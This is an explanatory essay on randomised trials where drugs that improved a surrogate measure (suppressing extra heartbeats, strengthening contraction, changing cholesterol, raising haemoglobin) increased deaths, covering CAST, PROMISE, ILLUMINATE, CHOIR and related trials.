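The trial was designed to find out whether suppressing extra beats prevents sudden death. Some cardiologists assumed that it does, and so thought it wrong to randomise, because half of the patients would lose an effective treatment. Several earlier trials with at least 100 patients had found no significant effect on deaths. The planners could not tell whether those trials had used the wrong drugs, too few patients or the wrong patients, or whether suppressing extra beats doesn't help. They excluded patients whose rhythm caused fainting or other severe symptoms, whom few doctors would have agreed to put on placebo.

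### Sixty-three deaths against twenty-six

When the safety board reviewed the data in April 1989, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the relative risk as 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5). The absolute risk difference was 4.6 percentage points over an average of ten months, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

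Once the investigators had collected all the records, the count was 63 of 755 against 26 of 743, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives the causes:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
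| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The final relative risk of death is 2.4, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.7. The absolute difference is 4.8 percentage points, or about one additional death for every 21 patients, though the data are compatible with anything from 14 to 40. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, and the final count adds only 11 deaths to the first, so it is not an independent check. But even the lower end of the confidence interval is a 50 per cent increase in risk.

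Deaths from irregular heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were more than two and a half times as common with the drugs as without them.

Doctors would have had no warning from their surviving patients, because fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups. Pratt and Moye (1990) add in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that earlier data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs showed no sign of the problem. The extra deaths continued throughout the ten months, which did not fit doctors' usual understanding of how a drug disturbs heart rhythm.

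### Moricizine

The safety board had seen no significant increase in deaths with moricizine, so the investigators continued with that drug alone. They now sought higher-risk patients, all of whom had to have an ejection fraction of 40 per cent or less and to have had a heart attack within the past 90 days. Patients with more serious rhythm disturbances could take part. The investigators also allowed a higher dose and compared moricizine with placebo from the first tablet, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

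In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment (relative risk 5.6, confidence interval 1.7 to 19). The long-term phase again included only patients who had got through the start of treatment. In that phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest caused by arrhythmia, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.40, from the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010)). The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991, when they calculated that the chance of finding a survival benefit had fallen below 8 per cent.

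The moricizine trial also bears on a criticism of the first trial. A letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, argued that every rhythm drug prevents some deaths and causes others, so the balance depends on how much danger the patients are in. Patients on placebo in the first trial rarely died of irregular rhythm, which left little for the drugs to prevent. The argument is sound in general, but the moricizine trial enrolled sicker patients, and suppressing their extra beats still did not improve their survival. This makes the theory that suppressing extra beats saves lives look much weaker, though it does not rule out a benefit from some other drug.

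### How blocking sodium can sustain a lethal rhythm

A heart muscle cell fires when sodium ions rush in through channels in its membrane. The resulting current sets off the neighbouring cells, so a wave of activity crosses the heart. After firing, a cell needs a fraction of a second to recover before it can fire again, which normally stops the wave from turning back.

Encainide and flecainide block some of the sodium channels. A stray cell then finds it harder to start an extra beat. But the same block weakens the current that passes from cell to cell, so normal beats also spread more slowly. In a heart with a scar, slow conduction makes re-entry more likely, in which one wave keeps circling and exciting the same muscle:

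1. A wave reaches the scar. Normally it passes along both sides and dies out where the two halves meet.
2. Damaged muscle recovers unevenly. If the cells on one side are not ready, the wave passes along the other side only.
3. The wave rounds the far end of the scar and travels back along the side that was blocked, where the cells have now recovered.
4. If the cells where it started have recovered too, they fire again and the wave begins another lap. If they have not, it dies out.

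An electrical wave can keep circling a scar only if its "wavelength", the wave's speed multiplied by the cells' recovery time, is shorter than the path around the scar (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the path is 12 centimetres long and cells recover in 0.25 seconds. At 50 centimetres a second the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so the wave runs into muscle that has not recovered and stops. If a drug slows the wave to 30 centimetres a second, the wavelength falls to 7.5 centimetres. The wave can then circle the path every 0.4 seconds and drive the heart at 150 beats a minute, a rhythm that may break down into fibrillation. A patient on the drug would have fewer extra beats, but each would be more likely to start a lethal rhythm.

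Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, add that flecainide makes recovery times more uneven in injured muscle, which favours the one-sided block in step 2. They think muscle with a poor blood supply is especially vulnerable. In CAST, the drugs' harm was linked to a type of heart attack that often leaves muscle alive but poorly supplied with blood.

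Re-entry is the leading explanation, and researchers have since simulated it on computers, but CAST did not establish it. The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanisms "remain unknown". Re-entry does not obviously explain why 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. Both drugs weaken the heart's contraction, which may have made a new attack harder to survive.

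If a short wavelength allows re-entry, a drug that lengthens the recovery time should help. The next drug, d-sotalol, does this by blocking potassium channels. In the SWORD trial of heart attack survivors with weak hearts, 5.0 per cent of patients on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1 per cent on placebo (relative risk 1.65). Lane and Tinker point out that the investigators let the recovery time lengthen to a degree that would be inconceivable in a trial today, because such lengthening can trigger another dangerous rhythm. They also note that nobody has shown that this rhythm caused the deaths.

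### Could doctors have known sooner?

In a trial of lorcainide in about 1980, nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo, but the results remained unpublished until 1993. The investigators had set the trial's size at about 100 patients because that was enough to detect a 25 per cent fall in serious rhythm disturbances. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the investigators wrote in 1993 that their results "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

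*Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, from Testing Treatments, describes a 1983 review that found no evidence that rhythm drugs reduced deaths. In 1988 researchers pooled 14 trials, mainly of lidocaine, an injected class I drug. The odds of early death were about a third higher with treatment, but the confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 95 per cent increase. A 1989 review of eight hospital trials found significantly more deaths with treatment.

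Hampton believes that pooling the trial results as they were published could have helped avoid tens of thousands of early deaths. The pooled results could have shown that there was no good evidence of benefit, but probably not that the drugs killed. In the 1993 analysis, 660 of 11,712 patients on class I drugs died, against 571 of 11,517 controls. Those totals presumably include CAST. Without its encainide and flecainide patients and their controls, the raw numbers give a relative risk of death of about 1.08, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.21. Lidocaine's effect on mortality remains unresolved. *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction* reviewed 37 trials, most of them small and at high risk of bias, and found no significant difference in deaths between lidocaine and placebo or no treatment.

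Doctors had enough reason to stop even without proof of harm, because they were giving powerful drugs to people who felt well and no benefit had been shown.

### How many Americans died?

The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial's results came out (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). After a year in the trial, 90 per cent of patients on an active drug were alive, compared with 95 per cent on placebo (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). If all 200,000 had been like the trial's patients, the drugs would have been killing about 10,000 people a year.

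Not all of them resembled the trial's patients. Many took the drugs for rhythm disturbances that begin in the upper chambers of the heart, or for harmless extra beats. If only a quarter were like the trial's patients and the rest came to no harm, the figure would be 2,500.

Some published estimates are far higher. In *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore wrote that rhythm drugs had killed more than 50,000 people in two years. At the trial's rate of harm, that would require 500,000 patients like those in CAST. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam war (about 47,000), which would require nearly a million such patients. Both estimates seem to hold only if the older class I drugs, which far more people took, were about as deadly as encainide and flecainide. The pooled trials suggest a much smaller effect.

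Anderson, Pratt and colleagues tested Moore's claim against national statistics in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997). The American death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 103 in 1990. It did not rise above this trend when sales of the two drugs peaked in 1987 and 1988, or drop below it when sales fell by 75 per cent after the trial. The researchers concluded that their data easily ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 additional deaths a year.

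This is good evidence against the highest estimates of deaths from the new drugs, but 6,000 deaths are harder to rule out. In a population of about 245 million, that is 2.4 per 100,000, or roughly half the normal yearly decline in the death rate. Better care for heart attacks could have hidden a rise that small. The test would also miss deaths from the older drugs, because total sales of class I drugs had been falling slowly before the trial. If the older drugs were as dangerous as the new ones, switching patients between them would not have changed the death rate. The two drugs probably killed thousands of Americans, but the exact number is unknown.

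### Patients the trial did not cover

Many doctors first heard about the results from newspapers and television, and were angry that they had to face frightened patients while knowing no more than the patients did. The government argued that reaching doctors separately would have taken months and might have led to more deaths. That seems right, given how many people were taking the drugs.

Afterwards the regulator limited both drugs to immediately life-threatening rhythm disturbances. CAST had excluded patients with such disturbances, so the trial had not tested the approved use. Maloney noted that drugs of this kind are both more likely to cause dangerous rhythms and less likely to work in these patients. A doctor might still accept that risk for someone who would probably die without treatment, but CAST provided no evidence for or against that decision.

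Flecainide remains a standard drug for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Guidelines went further than the trial and advised against it in almost any structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle. Tsiachris and colleagues argue that this advice is too broad. In one study they cite, patients with stable coronary disease and no previous heart attack took either flecainide or one of two other rhythm drugs. Over three years, 9.1 per cent of the flecainide group died, compared with 19.3 per cent of the others.

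That difference is too large to take at face value. After CAST, doctors had good reason to give flecainide only to their healthiest patients, much as surgeons once reserved radical mastectomy for the most treatable cancers. Another study in the same review found that patients with obstructed coronary arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's type. Tsiachris and colleagues call for randomised trials, which seems right, since doctors have trusted flecainide on weaker evidence before.

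### Making a failing heart beat harder

Like some rhythm drugs, some drugs for heart failure improved a measurement but increased deaths. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Fluid collects in the lungs and legs, and patients become breathless when walking or even lying down. In many patients the heart muscle contracts weakly, so drugs that strengthen contraction, called inotropes, seemed an obvious treatment.

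Most inotropes increase the calcium inside heart cells, which makes the muscle contract. Adrenaline does this through a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP. Milrinone blocks the enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, while xamoterol partly stimulates the receptors that adrenaline acts on. Ibopamine resembles dopamine, a hormone related to adrenaline. Vesnarinone works in several ways, including blocking the same enzyme as milrinone.

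Patients often did better at first. In a 12-week trial of 230 patients, milrinone added 82 seconds to the time they could walk on a treadmill, compared with placebo. Patients on xamoterol felt less breathless, though they could not exercise for longer. Vesnarinone improved patients' ratings of their quality of life at 8 and 16 weeks, and ibopamine had improved exercise capacity in some small studies. Four larger trials then counted deaths:

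| Drug and trial | Follow-up | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Patients treated per additional death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xamoterol, 1990 | 13 weeks | 32 of 352 (9.1%) | 6 of 164 (3.7%) | 18 |
| Milrinone, PROMISE, 1991 | 6 months (median) | 168 of 561 (30%) | 127 of 527 (24%) | 17 |
| Ibopamine, PRIME II, 1997 | About a year | 232 of 953 (24%) | 193 of 953 (20%) | 24 |
| Vesnarinone 60 mg, VEST, 1998 | 9 months (mean) | 292 of 1,275 (22.9%) | 242 of 1,280 (18.9%) | 25 |

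The evidence against any single drug that strengthens contraction is weaker than the evidence against encainide and flecainide. In PROMISE, milrinone raised the death rate by 28 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 61 per cent. The xamoterol trial recorded only 38 deaths, and its hazard ratio of 2.5 had a confidence interval from just above 1 to about 6. For ibopamine, the relative risk was 1.26 (1.04 to 1.53). The four trials are much more convincing together, because the drugs act in different ways and all of them increased deaths.

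In PROMISE, the death rate rose furthest, by 53 per cent, among the patients with the most severe symptoms, who in theory most needed a stronger heartbeat.

A trial reported in 1993 suggested that vesnarinone reduced mortality. Among 477 patients followed for six months, 13 died on 60 milligrams a day and 33 on placebo, a 62 per cent reduction with a confidence interval from 28 to 80 per cent. The researchers had also tried 120 milligrams, but stopped because too many patients died. The much larger VEST trial then tested the 60-milligram dose and found about 20 per cent more deaths than with placebo. Chance probably produced most of the apparent benefit in the first trial, which recorded only 46 deaths. Measuring mortality is therefore not enough to establish a benefit if few patients die, particularly when twice the dose has already proved dangerous.

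Jay Cohn and the other VEST investigators asked what treatment for heart failure should aim at. A patient who gasps when crossing a room might choose to feel better even at the expense of a slightly shorter life. This is a serious argument for offering such drugs near the end of life, as doctors still do with milrinone infusions, but it does not justify giving them to patients who expect to live longer.

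### Why stronger contraction might kill

Extra calcium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Heart cells keep calcium in an internal store and release it with each beat. An overfilled store can leak between beats. The cell then removes the leaked calcium in exchange for sodium, which brings a net positive charge into the cell and can make it fire early. Lane and Tinker describe this as one of the main ways dangerous ventricular rhythms begin. Most of the additional deaths in VEST were sudden, which fits this explanation.

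Inotropes also make the heart use more oxygen. Many patients with heart failure have narrowed coronary arteries that cannot supply the extra oxygen, so the drugs may injure muscle that is already short of blood. The body also responds to a weak heart by releasing adrenaline and related hormones, which strain the heart and weaken it further over months. A drug that imitates adrenaline adds to that strain. These explanations are compatible, and the trials cannot show how much each contributed.

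Digoxin, a drug related to the foxglove remedy that doctors have used for over 200 years, also strengthens contraction by raising calcium, but it slows the heart and does not work through cyclic AMP. In a trial of 6,800 patients published in 1997, 34.8 per cent died on digoxin and 35.1 per cent on placebo over about three years (relative risk 0.99, 0.91 to 1.07). Patients on digoxin were 28 per cent less likely to be admitted to hospital with worsening heart failure. Digoxin may have had two opposite effects on mortality that roughly cancelled out. Fewer patients on digoxin died of worsening heart failure (394 against 449), but more died of other heart problems (508 against 444), many presumably from rhythm disturbances.

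A related drug, digitoxin, did somewhat better in DIGIT-HF, a German-led trial published in 2025. The trial covered 1,212 patients, most of whom were also receiving modern treatment. Over three years, 39.5 per cent of the digitoxin group died or entered hospital with heart failure, compared with 44.1 per cent of the placebo group (hazard ratio 0.82, 0.69 to 0.98). For deaths alone the ratio was 0.86 (0.69 to 1.07), so the trial did not show that digitoxin prolongs life. Still, the results for the other inotropes do not justify concluding that every drug that strengthens the heartbeat raises mortality.

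### Beta-blockers in heart failure

The theory that led doctors to use inotropes also led them to avoid beta-blockers, which slow the heart and weaken its contraction. Doctors had also seen patients with heart failure get worse on beta-blockers, so textbooks warned against giving them to these patients. In 1975 a group in Gothenburg reported that seven patients with failing hearts had improved on beta-blockers, but most cardiologists remained sceptical for many years.

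Two large trials published in 1999 established that beta-blockers reduce deaths in heart failure. In CIBIS-II, 156 of 1,327 patients on the beta-blocker bisoprolol died, compared with 228 of 1,320 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.66 (0.54 to 0.81). Bisoprolol prevented one death for every 18 patients treated for a little over a year, and it reduced sudden deaths by more than 40 per cent. MERIT-HF, with 3,991 patients, found the same 34 per cent reduction in deaths with metoprolol, another beta-blocker.

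The doctors who had warned against beta-blockers were right that the drugs weaken contraction in the first few weeks. Starting on a full dose can put a patient in hospital, so doctors begin with a very small one and increase it slowly. After some months the ejection fraction usually rises above its level before treatment, probably because the heart recovers when adrenaline no longer drives it so hard.

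The success of beta-blockers suggested that damping down the adrenaline system protects a failing heart, but this theory also proved unreliable. Moxonidine acts on the brain to reduce the release of adrenaline-like hormones, and it lowered their level in the blood as intended. In a trial of 1,934 patients with heart failure, 54 died on moxonidine and 32 on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Bucindolol, a beta-blocker, did not significantly reduce deaths in a trial of 2,708 patients.

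Encainide and flecainide raised mortality in heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms, and moricizine did so in the first two weeks of treatment. Xamoterol, milrinone, ibopamine and vesnarinone raised mortality in patients with severe heart failure. The effect of flecainide in patients with stable heart disease and no previous heart attack is still disputed.

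## Randomised trials of drugs that correct a blood value: cholesterol and haemoglobin

Doctors have used drugs to correct abnormal blood values, much as they suppressed extra heartbeats after heart attacks. Patients with high cholesterol or low haemoglobin tend to die earlier, and drugs can change both values. Some cholesterol drugs prolong life, but clofibrate and torcetrapib increased deaths in large trials. Drugs that raise haemoglobin reduce anaemic patients' need for blood transfusions, but in trials, patients whose treatment aimed for normal levels had more strokes and, in some groups, more deaths.

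### How cholesterol travels

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels in particles made of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles deliver it to the tissues, but some get trapped in artery walls, where they help form fatty plaques. A heart attack usually begins when a plaque ruptures and a clot blocks the artery. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry some cholesterol back to the liver. Heart attacks are more common in people with high LDL and less common in people with high HDL, so doctors expected that lowering LDL or raising HDL would protect the heart.

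### Clofibrate and the Coronary Drug Project

In the 1960s the World Health Organization began a trial of clofibrate, then a popular cholesterol drug, in Edinburgh, Prague and Budapest. Investigators randomly assigned about 10,600 apparently healthy men aged 30 to 59, all with cholesterol in the top third of the range, to clofibrate or to capsules of olive oil. Over about five years the drug lowered cholesterol by 9 per cent and new coronary disease by 20 per cent. But after an average of 9.6 years of follow-up, the clofibrate group had 25 per cent more deaths (p < 0.01). The extra deaths came from many causes, including diseases of the liver, gallbladder and intestines. The excess was 47 per cent while the men were taking the drug and about 5 per cent afterwards, which suggests that the drug was responsible.

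*Should We Use PPAR Agonists to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk?* reports that doctors now rarely use clofibrate because it increased mortality, but overstates the evidence by calling the increase consistent. In the Coronary Drug Project, which had also tested oestrogen in men after heart attacks, 25.5 per cent of men on clofibrate died, compared with 25.4 per cent on placebo. The drug may have prevented enough heart deaths in these sicker men to offset the deaths it caused, or the WHO result may exaggerate the harm.

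The Coronary Drug Project randomised 8,341 men to clofibrate, very large doses of niacin (a B vitamin), dextrothyroxine, one of two doses of oestrogen, or placebo. Dextrothyroxine is the mirror image of the thyroid hormone thyroxine. Thyroid hormones lower cholesterol so reliably that doctors once measured cholesterol as an indirect test of thyroid function, as *Novel uses of thyroid hormones in cardiovascular conditions* recounts. Researchers hoped that dextrothyroxine would lower cholesterol without overstimulating the heart.

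Dextrothyroxine lowered cholesterol by about 12 per cent, but after three years 14.8 per cent of the men taking it had died, compared with 12.5 per cent on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The relative risk was 1.18, with a confidence interval from just under 1 to about 1.4. Thyroid hormones make the heart beat faster and, like inotropes, increase its need for oxygen, which may explain the extra deaths. Researchers then looked for related compounds that act only on the liver, according to *Thyroid Hormone Mimetics*.

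The investigators stopped the lower dose of oestrogen as well as the higher one, because it showed no sign of benefit. Slightly more men died on each dose than on placebo, though chance could explain the difference.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was meant to raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL particles. In 1990 researchers found that people born without working CETP have very high HDL and seemed to have less coronary disease, according to *Obicetrapib*, a review of a newer CETP blocker. Blocking CETP also prevented plaques in rabbits (*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* describes this and the early human studies).

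Pfizer tested its drug torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial. All 15,067 patients had heart disease or diabetes and took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. The trial was supposed to last four and a half years, but Pfizer stopped it in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, on the advice of its safety board. Major cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more common with torcetrapib (hazard ratio 1.25, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and deaths were 58 per cent more common (1.58, 1.14 to 2.19), or about one additional death for every 220 patients given torcetrapib.

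The table compares torcetrapib with some other cholesterol drugs:

| Drug and trial | Change in cholesterol | Deaths on the drug | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate, WHO trial, 1980 | Total down 9% | 25% more than in the comparison group | |
| Dextrothyroxine, Coronary Drug Project, 1972 | Total down about 12% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE, 2007 | HDL up 72%, LDL down 25% | 93 of 7,533 (1.2%) | 59 of 7,534 (0.8%) |
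| Niacin, HPS2-THRIVE, 2014 | HDL up 14%, LDL down 16% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES, 2012 | HDL up 31–40%, LDL unchanged | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Simvastatin, 4S, 1994 | HDL up 8%, LDL down 35% | 182 of 2,221 (8.2%) | 256 of 2,223 (11.5%) |

Of the drugs in the table, torcetrapib raised HDL the most, but only simvastatin, which barely changed HDL, clearly reduced deaths.

### Blood pressure, aldosterone and CETP

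Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, a side effect already seen in earlier trials. In ILLUMINATE, it raised systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, by 5.4 millimetres of mercury. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. Retaining sodium increases the fluid in the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, and too little potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Torcetrapib raises blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP, so this effect cannot come from blocking that protein.

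Blood pressure alone probably does not explain the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 1.5 per cent of the patients whose systolic pressure rose by no more than 2.5 millimetres died, compared with 0.9 per cent of those whose pressure rose more. Deaths were also more common in patients whose potassium fell or whose bicarbonate rose, both signs of excess aldosterone. These comparisons are weak evidence because patients were randomised to torcetrapib, not to changes in blood pressure or potassium. A failing heart, for example, might both limit the rise in a patient's blood pressure and make death more likely.

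Forty patients on torcetrapib died of non-cardiovascular causes, compared with 20 in the other group, and infections and cancers accounted for much of the difference. Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, measured proteins in stored blood from 494 of the patients. After three months, torcetrapib had changed the levels of 200 proteins. Many of these are involved in inflammation and immunity, and eight are involved in making or responding to aldosterone. Changes in immunity could explain the deaths from infection, but the study does not show that they did.

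*High-Density Lipoprotein* disputes the idea that side effects account for torcetrapib's failure. If the theory about cholesterol was right, it argues, the side effects must have caused enough harm to cancel a large benefit from lower LDL and an even larger one from higher HDL, and still produce extra deaths. This is a good objection to the belief that raising HDL protects the heart, but it is much less persuasive if only the change in LDL matters. In Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, the lipid specialist Kausik Ray gives the usual rule that cardiovascular events fall by about 22 per cent for each reduction in LDL of 38 milligrams per decilitre. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 22 milligrams per decilitre, which should have prevented about 13 per cent of events. To produce a 25 per cent rise instead, its other effects would have had to increase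 events by about 44 per cent. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the harm from encainide and flecainide.

Later drugs that block CETP also suggest that torcetrapib's side effects were to blame, since none of them raised mortality in its main trial.

### Drugs that only failed

Dalcetrapib raised HDL without lowering LDL, and it neither prevented heart attacks nor caused more deaths (*HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*). That result is better evidence against the HDL theory than torcetrapib's, because dalcetrapib had no comparable side effects that could have obscured the effect of raising HDL. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 30 per cent but also failed, perhaps because its trial lasted only a little over two years. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by about 9 per cent among more than 30,000 patients, roughly what its effect on LDL would predict, but its manufacturer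 never applied for approval.

Niacin did not reduce deaths during the Coronary Drug Project, but men who had taken it were about 11 per cent less likely to have died after 15 years. The much larger HPS2-THRIVE trial tested adding niacin to a statin in 25,673 patients. Niacin did not prevent heart attacks or strokes, and it caused more diabetes, serious bleeding and infections. The relative risk of death was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.21, so the trial did not show that niacin raises mortality, but it found no benefit that would justify the side effects.

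### Could anyone have known that statins were different?

Statins reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, which makes the liver take more LDL out of the blood. The Scandinavian 4S study was the first trial to show that a statin prolongs life. Simvastatin reduced deaths by 30 per cent (relative risk 0.70, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.85) in patients with heart disease. In 26 pooled statin trials, total mortality fell by 10 per cent for each reduction of about 39 milligrams per decilitre in LDL. The benefit is harder to detect in some groups. *Long-Term Effects of Statin Treatment in Elderly People* found 20 per cent fewer coronary deaths with pravastatin over 8.6 years in a trial of 5,804 people aged 70 to 82, but no effect on deaths from all causes.

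Before 1994, a sceptic could reasonably have argued that statins would raise mortality, as clofibrate had. American doctors had prescribed statins since 1987 because they lowered cholesterol, without proof that they saved lives. Researchers who pooled the older cholesterol trials had found fewer heart deaths but more deaths from accidents and violence, and some worried that low cholesterol was dangerous.

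There was some evidence in favour of statins. People who inherit defective LDL receptors have very high LDL and heart attacks at a young age, which suggested that LDL causes heart disease. Statins increase the number of these receptors, and they lower LDL far more than clofibrate did. This evidence supported lowering LDL, but it could not rule out harmful side effects of a particular drug. One statin, cerivastatin, caused fatal muscle breakdown, and Bayer withdrew it in 2001 after reports of about 50 such deaths.

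The rise in blood pressure on torcetrapib was a warning that doctors could have taken more seriously. Ultrasound studies of the arteries gave a second warning, but they finished too late. One followed 900 patients with inherited high cholesterol for two years. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that HDL rose by 52 per cent and LDL fell by 21 per cent, yet the artery walls did not improve and may have got worse.

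Ray points out that drugs acting on LDL in five different ways have now reduced cardiovascular disease. This makes LDL one of the best surrogate markers in medicine, far better than HDL or lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle. In one trial, the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78 per cent without preventing heart attacks (American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026)). A new drug that lowers LDL will therefore probably prevent some heart attacks, but its effect on LDL does not show whether it also causes harm.

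### Obicetrapib

That question now applies to obicetrapib, the first CETP blocker approved for use. In the BROADWAY trial, it lowered LDL by 32.6 per cent compared with placebo after 84 days and by 24.0 per cent after a year (NewAmsterdam Pharma, *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk*, 2025). The European Commission approved the drug in September 2026 and required the company to submit the final results of PREVAIL, its trial measuring heart attacks, strokes and deaths (secwatch.observer, *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide*, 2026).

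The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) lists lower LDL as the benefit and high blood pressure among the most common side effects. The summary gives no rates for placebo, and high blood pressure is common in such patients, so the listing does not show that obicetrapib shares torcetrapib's problem. NewAmsterdam reported no safety concerns in BROADWAY.

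The company planned an interim analysis of PREVAIL for late 2026 and expects results in the first quarter of 2027. Its executives have described trends in the blinded data as encouraging, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. But blinded data combine the patients on obicetrapib with those on placebo, so a low overall rate of heart attacks cannot show that the drug prevents them. Obicetrapib seems more likely to help than to harm, given the results with anacetrapib, but it would still have been safer to wait a few months for the trial.

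### Anaemia and erythropoietin

Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Healthy adults usually have between 12 and 17 grams per decilitre of blood, and people with anaemia have less. Doctors also measure the haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, which is roughly three times the haemoglobin figure.

Healthy kidneys respond to a shortage of oxygen by releasing erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red cells. Damaged kidneys release too little, which causes anaemia. Cancer and chemotherapy also cause anaemia, by suppressing the marrow. From 1989 American doctors could inject a manufactured version of the hormone, epoetin, and later a longer-acting one, darbepoetin. With treatment, severely anaemic dialysis patients needed far fewer transfusions and had more energy.

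Because partly correcting anaemia helped patients, doctors expected that raising haemoglobin to normal would help more, by protecting the heart. An anaemic patient's heart has to pump more blood to deliver the same oxygen, and over the years its main chamber thickens and enlarges, which often precedes heart failure. In studies of dialysis patients, those with higher haemoglobin also lived longer.

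### Aiming for normal

Four large trials tested raising haemoglobin in patients with kidney disease. The first three compared a higher target with a lower one. The fourth, TREAT, compared darbepoetin with placebo, and patients on placebo received the drug only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL.

| Trial | Patients | Haemoglobin targets (g/dl) | Deaths, higher target | Deaths, lower target or placebo |
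|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit, 1998 | 1,233 on dialysis, with heart disease | About 14 and 10 | 183 of 618 (29.6%) | 150 of 615 (24.4%) |
| CHOIR, 2006 | 1,432 not on dialysis | 13.5 and 11.3 | 52 of 715 (7.3%) | 36 of 717 (5.0%) |
| CREATE, 2006 | 603 not on dialysis | 13–15 and 10.5–11.5 | 31 of 301 (10.3%) | 21 of 302 (7.0%) |
| TREAT, 2009 | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis | 13 and placebo | 412 of 2,012 (20.5%) | 395 of 2,026 (19.5%) |

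The investigators stopped the Normal Hematocrit trial early because it had almost no chance of showing a benefit. Their 1998 article gave the relative risk of death or a heart attack as 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9, so readers could conclude that the higher target had not been shown to do harm. In 2012 Daniel Coyne, a kidney specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, compared the article with the report that the manufacturer had sent to the American drug regulator in 1996. The article's interval was much wider than the usual 95 per cent interval would be for a trial with 366 deaths or heart attacks, because it allowed for the investigators' repeated looks at the data. A 95 per cent interval showed that the higher target had significantly increased the risk, and the relative risk of death alone was 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54).

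A stricter confidence interval is reasonable for deciding when to stop a trial, but it is a poor way to report harm to doctors. Coyne also found that patients assigned to the higher target had no better quality of life, although the article had reported better physical function in patients whose haematocrit was higher. Regulators had the full report for ten years before CHOIR and CREATE were published, but most doctors did not have it.

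In CHOIR, the combined rate of deaths, heart attacks, strokes and admissions for heart failure was 34 per cent higher with the higher target (hazard ratio 1.34, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). There were 12 strokes in each group. CREATE tested whether treating anaemia early was beneficial. Nearly all patients in the higher-target group received epoetin, compared with about a third of the lower group in the first year (*An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*). The trial found no reduction in cardiovascular events, and patients in the higher group needed dialysis sooner. *Cardiac biomarkers and health-related quality of life in new hemodialysis patients* describes a trial that tested the theory about the heart directly, by keeping one group of dialysis patients at an average haemoglobin of about 13 and another at about 11. After nearly two years, it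 found no difference in heart structure between the groups.

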